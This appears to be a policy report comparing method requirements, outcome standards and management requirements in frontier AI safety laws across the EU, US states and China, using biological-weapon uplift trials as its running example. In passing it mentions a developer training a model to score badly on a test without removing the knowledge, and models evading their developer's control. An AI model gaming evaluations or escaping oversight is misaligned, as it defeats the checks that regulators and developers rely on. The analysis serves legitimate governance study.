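# Requiring Methods or Requiring Outcomes in AI Safety Regulation

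## What is the difference between requiring methods and requiring outcomes?

Governments can regulate dangerous industries by requiring methods or outcomes. A *method requirement* obliges a firm to take a particular action, such as fitting a certain type of valve. An *outcome standard* obliges it to reach or avoid a certain result, such as keeping emissions under a limit, and lets it choose how. Lawmakers face the same choice over artificial intelligence, chiefly over *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The choice is difficult for AI because nobody can readily measure whether a model is safe, and safety methods go out of date quickly.

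Regulators worry that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers call such help *uplift*, meaning how much better a person does with the model than with the internet alone. Its size depends heavily on what the experimenters measure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

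Results were different when novices did the physical laboratory work themselves, in a randomised trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The 153 participants did not complete significantly more tasks with a model's help, though they made modest gains on intermediate steps, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). The review attributes much of the remaining difficulty to tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people do not learn from text. It also cites a later analysis that disputes this, arguing that newer models can accurately guide a user through a complete virus-recovery procedure.

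Developers look for dangerous abilities before they release a model. A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. In *red-teaming*, testers try to make a system behave harmfully so that the developer finds the faults first.

The AI company Reflection describes one such capability evaluation in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It tested whether a pre-release version of its Beam model helped novices more than another company's model, Kimi K3, did. Participants, who did not know which model they had, had to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. Reflection's rubric listed 14 elements that a plan would need to work in a laboratory. Nobody tried out the plans, the sample was small, one result was a large outlier, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded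 that neither model gives novices material help. The data don't establish this, because a trial too small to detect a difference between two models may also be too small to detect help that both of them give.

### Four rules against one risk

A legislature that wanted to reduce this risk and had a trial like Reflection's to work with could write at least four quite different rules.

| | Means: take an action | Ends: reach or avoid a result |
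|---|---|---|
| **Micro: one cause of the problem** | *Testing rule.* Before release, run the specified trial of whether the model helps novices plan a biological weapon. | *Score rule.* Do not release a model if novices who use it score above a set level in that trial. |
| **Macro: the whole problem** | *Planning rule.* Analyse how your models could contribute to a biological attack, write a plan to manage the risk, and follow it. | *No-harm rule.* Do not cause or enable a biological attack. |

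The grid comes from the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The US pipeline safety regulator had asked the Academies, which advise the American government on science, to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" regulation. The Academies' committee decided that these terms were part of the problem and set out its own scheme in the second chapter, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*.

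Its columns separate means from ends. A means-based rule requires a firm to take or avoid an action, while an ends-based rule requires it to achieve or avoid a result. The testing rule is means-based because a developer satisfies it by running the trial, whatever the trial shows. If every novice produced a workable plan, the developer could still release the model without breaking the testing rule, but doing so would break the score rule.

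The rows separate rules that target a cause of a problem (micro) from rules that target the problem itself (macro). Car safety rules are mostly micro. American regulators set separate requirements for lighting, braking, stability and occupant protection, each of which addresses one contributor to road deaths. For fuel economy they used a macro rule, which sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and lets the manufacturer decide how to balance weight, engines and aerodynamics.

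In the biological case, a novice's use of a released model is only one path to an attack. Someone trained in a neighbouring field might gain more from the model, and a user might alter it after release. Chan and colleagues describe this happening with Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers trained it further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest part of the ability that the developers had tried to withhold. A developer could honestly pass the score rule without closing these paths, which the planning rule requires it to look for.

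The no-harm rule is the least like an ordinary regulation. It contains no instruction that an inspector could check in advance, and the penalty comes after the damage. The committee counts general duties as no-harm rules, such as the American law that employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure, along with liability for oil spills. Such rules can still change behaviour before any harm occurs. For example, maintenance staff put out wet-floor signs because their employer wants to avoid paying for injuries from falls.

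Real rules often fall into more than one category of the grid. A regulator may order workers to wear protective equipment (a means) that has passed a test of fire resistance (an end). Disclosure duties are even harder to classify, and the committee sorts them by purpose. A duty to publish safety information is micro-means if it is meant to help customers judge a product, and macro-means if it is meant to make the firm notice its own contribution to the wider problem and act on it. The classification of a law that requires AI developers to publish safety documents therefore depends on the purpose of publication.

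The rest of this report calls the testing rule a *method requirement* and the no-harm rule an *outcome standard*. The score rule is a *test standard*, a type of outcome standard under which passing a set test counts as reaching the outcome. The planning rule is a *management requirement*, which requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it.

### Why the usual labels mislead

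Most regulators and lawyers would call the testing rule prescriptive and the score rule performance-based. The National Academies committee objects to these terms partly because "prescriptive" sounds rigid and "performance-based" sounds modern. Its larger objection is that people use "performance-based" both for rules that set a measurable result and for management requirements, which set no result.

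In 2002 the American pipeline safety office issued rules requiring operators to set up programmes to manage the integrity of their pipes. The office described these rules as "written using a performance-based approach" (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003, *Performance-Based Regulation*), but the committee later classed integrity management rules of this type as macro-means.

The committee reasons that a management requirement lets a firm choose its valves, tests and safeguards but not its management process. The firm must do the analysis, write the plan and revise it on schedule, and it may not substitute another activity that it thinks would work better. It also does not have to show that its accidents have become rarer. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who sat on the committee, and Thomas Menzies, who directed the study, stress this in an essay of the same title in The Regulatory Review.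 They add that firms would struggle to show such a fall anyway where catastrophes are already rare. The committee guesses that the freedom over details caused the mislabelling, because outcome standards offer a similar freedom.

A law that requires an AI developer to write and follow a safety framework requires a method, though it can look like a law about outcomes because it names catastrophic risk and prescribes no particular test. The developer complies by doing those two things, and whether the risk falls depends on what the developer put in the framework.

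An outcome standard does not always give firms a choice of method. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, uses a rule that every new car must have a certain type of catalytic converter as its example of a method requirement. But when the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one of its tailpipe limits by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most engine makers had to fit catalytic converters because nothing else then available would meet the limit. The National Academies committee treats such a limit and a rule requiring the converter as equivalent in the short run. Over a longer period, the limit has an advantage because a firm that invents something better can use it without waiting for the regulator to amend the rule.

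### Specific rules and general ones

A rule can be vague or exact whether it requires a method or an outcome. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of weeds beside a railway line. One rule might require that vegetation not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, while another might require that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both rules require outcomes, and neither tells the railway to mow or to spray. The first is looser, so it gives the railway and the inspector more to argue about.

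Method requirements also range from loose to tight. An order to use "monitoring technology" leaves nearly every choice open, while an order to install a particular sensor leaves none. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a talk to pipeline regulators, Coglianese (2019) lists how tight a standard is and how close its required result is to the regulator's real goal as separate ways in which outcome standards can differ.

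Outcome standards and method requirements can each be specific or vague. For the biological risk, a legislature could set a very specific outcome standard by requiring that the yearly chance of a developer's models enabling an attack stay below one in a million. "Be safe" is a vague outcome standard. A protocol that fixes the number of novices, their tasks and the scoring is a specific method requirement. "Test adequately" is also a method requirement, since it commands an action, but it is so vague that two honest developers could read it in opposite ways.

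Whether a requirement is general or specific is a separate question from whether it concerns an outcome or a method, but the two are easily confused because familiar examples differ in both respects. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a general principle about an outcome, that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure", with a specific rule about a method, that developers must evaluate them for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. The paper is about how specific AI rules should be. An argument for general wording might support a general method requirement, such as "test adequately", as much as an outcome standard.

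The word "standard" can also cause confusion. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), a classic of the economics of law, defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, typically when a court decides the case. A limit of one in a million is an outcome standard, but it is a rule in Kaplow's sense.

A limit can also be precise without being measurable. Regulators check some limits with direct readings, such as those from a monitor in a smokestack, and others with predictions, such as those from a computer simulation of a nuclear plant. They could only check a one-in-a-million limit on the risk of AI-enabled attacks with predictions, so they would be judging the developer's model of that risk.

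### Outcomes that a regulator cannot observe

*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) argues that outcome standards can work badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. An *unobservable outcome* is a result that a regulator cannot measure in time to enforce a rule.

The harm may be rare. Suppose an oil company halves its yearly chance of a major explosion, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Its chance of going ten years without one rises from about 90 percent to about 95 percent. A regulator who sees ten years without an explosion therefore learns very little about whether the company made the improvement.

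The harm may be delayed. Mercury from power stations contributes to neurological illness and cancer, but a regulator who waited until people fell ill would be years too late to stop the emissions responsible.

The harm may also be hard to trace to one firm. An attacker might consult three chatbots, a textbook and a former colleague, and no investigator could say with confidence which of them made the difference. An AI-assisted biological attack could have all three features, so although the no-harm rule prohibits exactly what everybody wants to prevent, it gives a regulator almost nothing to enforce before one happens.

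Regulators usually respond with a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the outcome. For mercury, the American proxy is the weight a plant emits per unit of energy it produces. It works well because instruments can measure it and scientists understand how emissions lead to illness. The score rule also relies on a proxy, but one with a much weaker link to the harm. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks specialised questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1 percent. Chan and colleagues caution that such a result does not establish that a model can carry out an experiment from beginning to end. The National Academies committee also warns of the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. A regulator may pick the proxy that is easiest to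 measure when something else matters more to the risk.

### Paper compliance

*Paper compliance* means satisfying the inspector without reducing the risk. It takes two forms.

A firm creates a *false record* when it claims to have done or achieved something it has not. The National Academies committee notes that organisations that collect data on their own performance sometimes manipulate or invent the figures. An AI developer would create a false record if it tested an earlier version of a model but reported the trial as a test of the version it released.

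*Ineffective compliance* occurs when a firm follows the rule without reducing the risk. A developer under the testing rule could run the trial as required, file the alarming results and release the model unchanged. Under the score rule, it could train the model to do badly on the trial's particular questions without removing the underlying knowledge. Compliance can even increase the risk. The committee cites research on American rules that required risk management plans for hazardous chemicals. Some smaller firms moved chemicals off-site to get below the legal threshold, and some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe storage.

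False records and ineffective compliance call for different remedies. Regulators can punish a firm for falsifying records because that is illegal, but ineffective compliance breaks no rule, so they can't punish it until the rule is rewritten. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Offshore oil workers use the term "pencil-whipping" for producing thick safety documentation that has little to do with what happens on the platform. The documents are false records if they report inspections that nobody carried out, but if the rule required only that the documents exist, the company has complied in full.

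## Do current AI laws require methods or outcomes?

The AI safety laws enacted by October 2026 are mostly management requirements with disclosure duties attached. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois each require the largest developers to write down how they handle their models' most serious risks and then to follow what they wrote. None of these laws sets a maximum risk of catastrophe for a released model. New York came closest in 2025, when its legislature passed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it replaced the ban the following year. China's rules set numerical pass marks, mainly for offensive and illegal content.

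### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models on the European market. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The main clauses are in Article 55.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the Act's wording, which requires a company to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The company must also conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). Both are method requirements, though they are looser than the testing rule in the biological example because the Act specifies an activity and a standard of quality but no particular test. A company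 that tests competently complies with this clause even if the results are alarming.

Another clause requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This is probably best read as a management requirement. Although "mitigate" suggests a required result, the clause sets no level to which the risk must fall, so a company that slightly reduced a large risk would have mitigated it in the ordinary sense.

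The Act also requires an adequate level of cybersecurity protection. This is an outcome standard because a company may reach that level by any means, but whoever judges the case must decide what level is adequate.

Companies can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice or a harmonised European standard. Under Article 55, a company that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the European Commission.

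### The EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns Article 55 of the EU AI Act into ten commitments. Signing is voluntary, and the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still describes it as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

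A signatory must run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", which have to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The chapter gives question sets, red-teaming and studies of human uplift only as examples. Its glossary defines "best practice" as whatever developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology beyond that. The duty therefore becomes more demanding as the field advances, without anyone amending the text. It is also hard to enforce, because an official alleging a breach has to show what the state of the art was when the company ran its tests.

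Every signatory must examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

For each of these, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The chapter accepts either a number or a rating such as "moderate".

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable", and an earlier sentence in the same commitment makes the signatory responsible for that determination. The signatory also writes the criteria. It must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, include at least one tier that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin for errors in its testing.

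If a developer ran a trial like Reflection's and found that its new model gives novices a great deal of help in planning a biological attack, it could not simply release the model and file the results under the Code. It might add filters that block questions about dangerous viruses, reassess the risk, judge the remaining risk acceptable, and then release the model. It would have to send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a detailed justification and a list of the conditions under which that justification would fail. This resembles a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

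The AI Office does not have to approve the model before release. The signatory must provide its report by the time it puts the model on the market, though a signatory acting in good faith may send an interim report and provide the full version up to 15 business days late. The Office could object afterwards that the criteria were poor, since the chapter requires them to be "appropriate", which the glossary ties to the purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. This gives the regulator stronger grounds for objecting than a bare duty to have a policy would. Still, the signatory first decides what level of risk is acceptable, so the release rule is a management requirement even though it can stop a release.

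Some other parts of the chapter are much more exact. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious incident must send a first report within two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These are method requirements, and officials can check them just by comparing dates, if they hear about the incident.

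The chapter's rules on theft come closest to an outcome standard with a stated level. Someone who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, can run it without the developer's safeguards. A signatory must set a security goal that covers insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with substantial attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This makes the required result fairly concrete. An appendix lists security measures, but a signatory may replace many of them with others that achieve the same objectives. The Commission could hire ten professionals to attempt a break-in, though one failed attempt would be weak evidence that the next would fail. The duty doesn't cover what paying customers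 do with the model, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

The chapter also contains a small test standard. If a new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on light-weight benchmarks, and the company knows of no other reason to think it riskier, the company may treat it as "similarly safe or safer". It can then skip some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access and publishing a summary of its safety report. The standard compares the new model's risk with an older model's but sets no absolute level of risk for either. If the older model was on the market before the chapter came out, it need not have gone through the Code's assessment, but the company must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

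### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The full text is available in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53* (2025). The act's heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

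The law defines *catastrophic risk* by its result, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

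The next clause requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a *frontier AI framework*, a document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. The clause does not forbid developers to create a catastrophic risk, and the law does not state what the thresholds should be or how strong the safeguards must be. The framework requirement is almost the same as the planning rule in the biological example.

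The company must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model. Much of the required content is trivial, such as the company's website, the release date and the languages the model supports. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. Under the National Academies committee's scheme, how to classify such duties depends on why the legislature imposed them. According to SB 53's opening findings, mandatory reporting is needed to give the government and the public timely and accurate information. By that reasoning, publication is mainly a method requirement, though a company might also manage its risks better because it expects outsiders to read about them.

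California's SB 53 would constrain the developer with the alarming trial less than the European Code would. The developer could release the model without new safeguards if its own framework allowed that and it published an honest summary of the assessment. It could not lie about the trial, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This prohibition targets false records and does not address ineffective compliance.

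SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. The phrase "due care" appears in a statement of legislative intent, where it creates no duty. Earlier California proposals, including the vetoed SB 1047, were more demanding. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that the initial proposals would have included outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI.

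### The ban that New York replaced

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if the release would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as JD Supra, a legal publisher, reported. It also required a written safety protocol describing in detail how the company would test whether a model posed such a risk, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate.

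The prohibition was an outcome standard. It applied to the risk that a release would create, whatever tests the company had run, so a developer could follow its protocol perfectly and still break the law. Unlike the no-harm rule, it would have let the state act before anybody was hurt. The developer with the alarming trial would have had to consider whether a court would find its release unreasonable.

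The bill's weakness was that it gave no number for "unreasonable", so later regulation or litigation would have to settle the meaning, as JD Supra pointed out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she announced an agreement with the legislature to change it. She signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as bringing the Act into line with California's law.

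The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, removes the ban by repealing the whole 2025 article and replacing it with a near copy of SB 53. The new text has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same duty to write, publish and follow a framework, though New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the framework duty covers, with revenue of $500 million, the first penalty could reach 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

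The amended Act still contains a bar on deployment, but it depends on filing and payment rather than on danger. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. Failing to file it can cost $1,000 a day.

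Davis Wright Tremaine stresses the broad rulemaking power that the Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services. The Act lets the department write rules to implement it and mentions additional reporting and publication requirements, but it does not expressly authorise a ceiling on risk. A further bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in May, would go further by ordering the department to set minimum standards for frameworks "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Preventing unreasonable risk would be the purpose of those standards, but the developer's duty would be to have a framework that meets them, so the old ban would not return.

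### Illinois adds an auditor

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the three states' laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, and that OpenAI has endorsed this shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. Illinois differs mainly in requiring a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step further than the other two laws.

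The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and hire an auditor from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

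The auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", reporting whether the developer has substantially complied, explaining any material deviations and assessing the company's internal controls. Since the section requires a framework without setting its content, the auditor does not have to decide whether the thresholds are too high or whether the safeguards work. In the biological example, an auditor could catch a company that had promised a second trial and never run it. But if the framework permitted release after an alarming trial, the auditor could report full compliance. The audit is therefore a method requirement that checks a management requirement. It should make false records harder to maintain, but it does little to identify developers that comply with the section while their safeguards fail.

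### Federal reporting and a voluntary accord

The United States has no federal statute like these. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, came closest to a national rule. It required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and security and to report the results of red-team tests. It set a provisional threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which the three states later adopted. A company had to report bad results, but the order did not forbid it to release the model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

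On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If Congress enacted its commitments, they would be management requirements, similar to those in the Illinois law.

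### China's pass marks

Chinese regulators rely on tests with numerical pass marks. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In February 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, explained how to do this in a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted its approach and took effect in November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so the practical force of GB/T 45654-2025 comes from the assessment and registration process.

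TC260-003 lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of other people's rights. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and the service passes only if at least 90 percent of its answers are acceptable.

In a separate test of refusals, assessors draw at least 300 questions from a set that the service should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. They draw at least 300 more from a set that it should answer, which includes questions about Chinese history, culture and politics, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. The second limit is sensible because a company could otherwise pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

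The document has similar limits for training data. Reviewers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 percent of them must be acceptable. A separate automated check uses keywords and classifiers on at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of the items checked must pass.

These are the clearest test standards in AI law, but companies assemble the test questions themselves. The standard sets the size of the question bank, the topics and the pass mark, so two services could both score 92 percent on banks of very different difficulty. The pass marks also don't cover most of what American and European laws call catastrophic or systemic risk. TC260-003 includes an instruction for companies to pay attention to the possible use of AI in making biological weapons, but no test for it.

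### Which clauses set a level of safety?

| Rule | What the developer must do | Type | Who sets the level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods | Method requirement | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Management requirement | Nobody, in the text |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Ensure adequate cybersecurity | Outcome standard, vague | Whoever judges the case |
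| EU Code, release decision | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Management requirement | The developer, subject to challenge |
| EU Code, security goal | Protect weights against attackers of a stated strength | Outcome standard, with listed methods | The Code, as a minimum |
| EU Code, "similarly safe" models | Score no higher than an older model, to earn lighter duties | Test standard | The older model's scores |
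| California, New York and Illinois | Write, publish and follow a framework | Management requirement | The developer |
| California, New York and Illinois | Publish reports and report incidents | Method requirement | Nobody |
| Illinois | Hire an independent auditor every year | Method requirement | Nobody |
| New York, 2025 version (repealed) | Do not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Outcome standard, vague | The courts |
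| China, TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | Reach pass marks on content and refusals | Test standard | The standard, with the company's questions |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Report red-team results | Method requirement | Nobody |
| White House accord of 2026 (voluntary) | Set up internal controls, an outside audit and a board committee | Management requirement, if it were law | Nobody |

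Some clauses require developers to meet a level of safety, but regulators have specified that level only for the theft of model weights and the content of chatbot answers. Developers themselves chose every level now in force for the risk that a released model helps somebody kill large numbers of people.

A safety threshold that a developer sets for itself can still have legal force. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model if novices using it score above a set mark in a biological planning trial. California, New York and Illinois require the developer to comply with its framework, so the state's attorney general can enforce the promise as a test standard. This is probably the most important thing these laws do for safety, because a company that abandons a published commitment under commercial pressure now risks a penalty as well as embarrassment.

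The developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, the state laws give it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but they don't require the state's approval or a threshold as strict as the old one. A European signatory has less freedom, since it must send the AI Office any update within five business days and keep its framework at least state-of-the-art. The state laws also give cautious lawyers a reason to recommend vague frameworks, because a company is less likely to breach a framework that makes few specific commitments.

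The state laws mention actual harm in their definitions of a critical safety incident, which include deaths from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and they require developers to report such incidents. A developer whose model contributed to a biological attack in New York would have complied with the RAISE Act if it had followed its framework, filed its documents, told the truth and reported the attack within 72 hours. The Act gives victims no right to sue, so they would have to rely on other law, such as ordinary negligence, which the Act leaves in place.

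## When does regulatory theory favour one over the other?

Most of the AI safety laws now in force are management requirements, but economists usually advise requiring outcomes. The US government has given its agencies the same advice for decades. The National Academies committee points to President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which directs agencies to set performance objectives where feasible instead of specifying how firms must behave. In 2003 the White House budget office wrote that performance standards "are generally preferred to design standards". This advice depends on conditions that AI may not meet.

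### The case for letting firms choose

Coglianese and Nash, summarising a workshop of regulators and researchers, give two main reasons to prefer outcome standards. Each firm can look for the cheapest way to reach the required result, and the rule still works when technology changes or new hazards appear.

Suppose a regulator wants two factories to halve their smoke. Either could do this by fitting a filter for $4 million. The newer one could instead switch to a cleaner fuel for $1 million, but the older one would first have to rebuild its furnaces for $9 million. If the regulator orders both to fit filters, they spend $8 million between them. If it orders both to halve their smoke, the newer factory switches fuel, the older one fits a filter, and they spend $5 million for the same reduction.

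A regulator could make the same saving with method requirements by ordering one factory to switch fuel and the other to fit a filter. But it would need to know what each option costs at each site, and the owners have little reason to share that information. Under the outcome standard, it only needs to measure the emissions from each chimney.

The outcome standard also rewards invention. If an engineer at the older factory finds a way to halve the smoke for $2 million, the factory saves $2 million. Under the filter rule, it would have to buy the filter anyway.

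Even an outcome standard can waste money if it sets the same limit for everyone. The newer factory might be able to remove far more than half of its smoke cheaply, and it would then cost less overall for the older factory to pay for those extra cuts than to make them itself. Tradable permits allow this, but they also depend on accurate readings from both chimneys.

Some firms prefer specific instructions, because working out how to meet an outcome standard costs money and a small firm may not have the staff. When the American pipeline regulator extended its management requirements to local gas networks, many of the small utilities complained that they would have preferred specific commands. This objection probably matters less for frontier developers, which employ more AI specialists than any regulator.

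### When a regulator cannot measure the result

The argument for outcome standards depends on regulators being able to measure the outcome, as they can with emissions from a chimney. They cannot measure the risk of a rare catastrophe this way, so they have to judge predictions. One participant in the workshop that Coglianese and Nash describe worried that this would lead to "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms honestly interpret their own models and data in whatever way makes their plans look safe. Their article suggests that method requirements may be better when the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well.

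Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, turned these considerations into a general scheme. They observe that if writing and enforcing rules cost nothing, every type of rule would work equally well, since a regulator could write an endlessly detailed method requirement and update it daily. Because rules do cost something, the regulator should choose the type that achieves its aim at the lowest total cost to itself and to firms.

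That cost depends on how easily the regulator can measure what firms produce, including harms such as pollution, or find a close proxy for it. It also depends on how alike the firms are. Coglianese and Lazer call an industry homogeneous only if most firms operate in similar ways and their technology stays much the same over time.

| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology changes |
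|---|---|---|
| **Regulator can measure results cheaply** | Outcome standard or method requirement | Outcome standard |
| **Regulator cannot measure results cheaply** | Method requirement | Management requirement |

When firms are similar, method requirements cost less because the regulator can study one solution and apply it to all of them. If results can also be measured, Coglianese and Lazer expect outcome standards to be more cost-effective, since firms can still look for a better solution.

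They recommend management requirements where both conditions fail, and give meat processing as one example. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. Processing methods were also changing quickly. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to identify the points in its process where it could control contamination, set limits at those points, monitor them and correct any failure.

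Frontier AI developers are few and use fairly similar methods, so at any one moment they look homogeneous. But their technology is far from stable, and Coglianese and Lazer's test requires both homogeneity and stability. If regulators also cannot measure catastrophic risk, the scheme favours a management requirement, which the EU, California, New York and Illinois mostly chose.

Coglianese and Lazer add that a management requirement works only if firms have a reason to plan honestly. Some plans pay for themselves, and a firm will make and follow those without any law. Others would also pay for themselves, but the firm doesn't expect enough benefit to make them. For these, the government only has to require planning. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan.

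In the harder and probably most common case, the firm gains from neither the planning nor the safeguards, so the regulator must enforce both. But a firm that must carry out whatever its plan recommends has a reason to avoid discovering expensive problems, or to hide those it finds. The American state laws on AI oblige developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that searches thoroughly for biological risks may commit itself to costly safeguards that a competitor avoids by searching less. A regulator can reduce this incentive by specifying how thoroughly developers must search, which brings back part of a method requirement.

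### When nobody knows which methods work

Similarity among firms is an imperfect guide to whether requiring a method will reduce risk, because firms can all use the same method without anybody knowing whether it works. Ten AI developers might run identical red-teaming exercises, which a regulator could easily make compulsory, yet the exercises might miss the dangerous behaviour every time.

The management scholar William Ouchi addressed this question for managers and their staff in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979). A manager can watch what people do or measure what they produce, but watching is useful only if the manager knows which actions lead to the result.

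The manager of a tin can factory knows what every worker should do and can correct anyone who does something else. The owner of a fashion boutique cannot write down what makes a good salesperson, but she can count sales. Managers of the Apollo moon programme could control either methods or outcomes, since its engineers understood the steps in detail and everybody could see whether the spacecraft reached the moon.

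Ouchi's remaining example is a research laboratory. Its director cannot prescribe the steps that lead to a discovery, and the value of a discovery may not become clear for many years. Ouchi recommends *clan control*, in which an organisation selects people who share its aims, immerses them in its values for a long time, and then largely trusts them.

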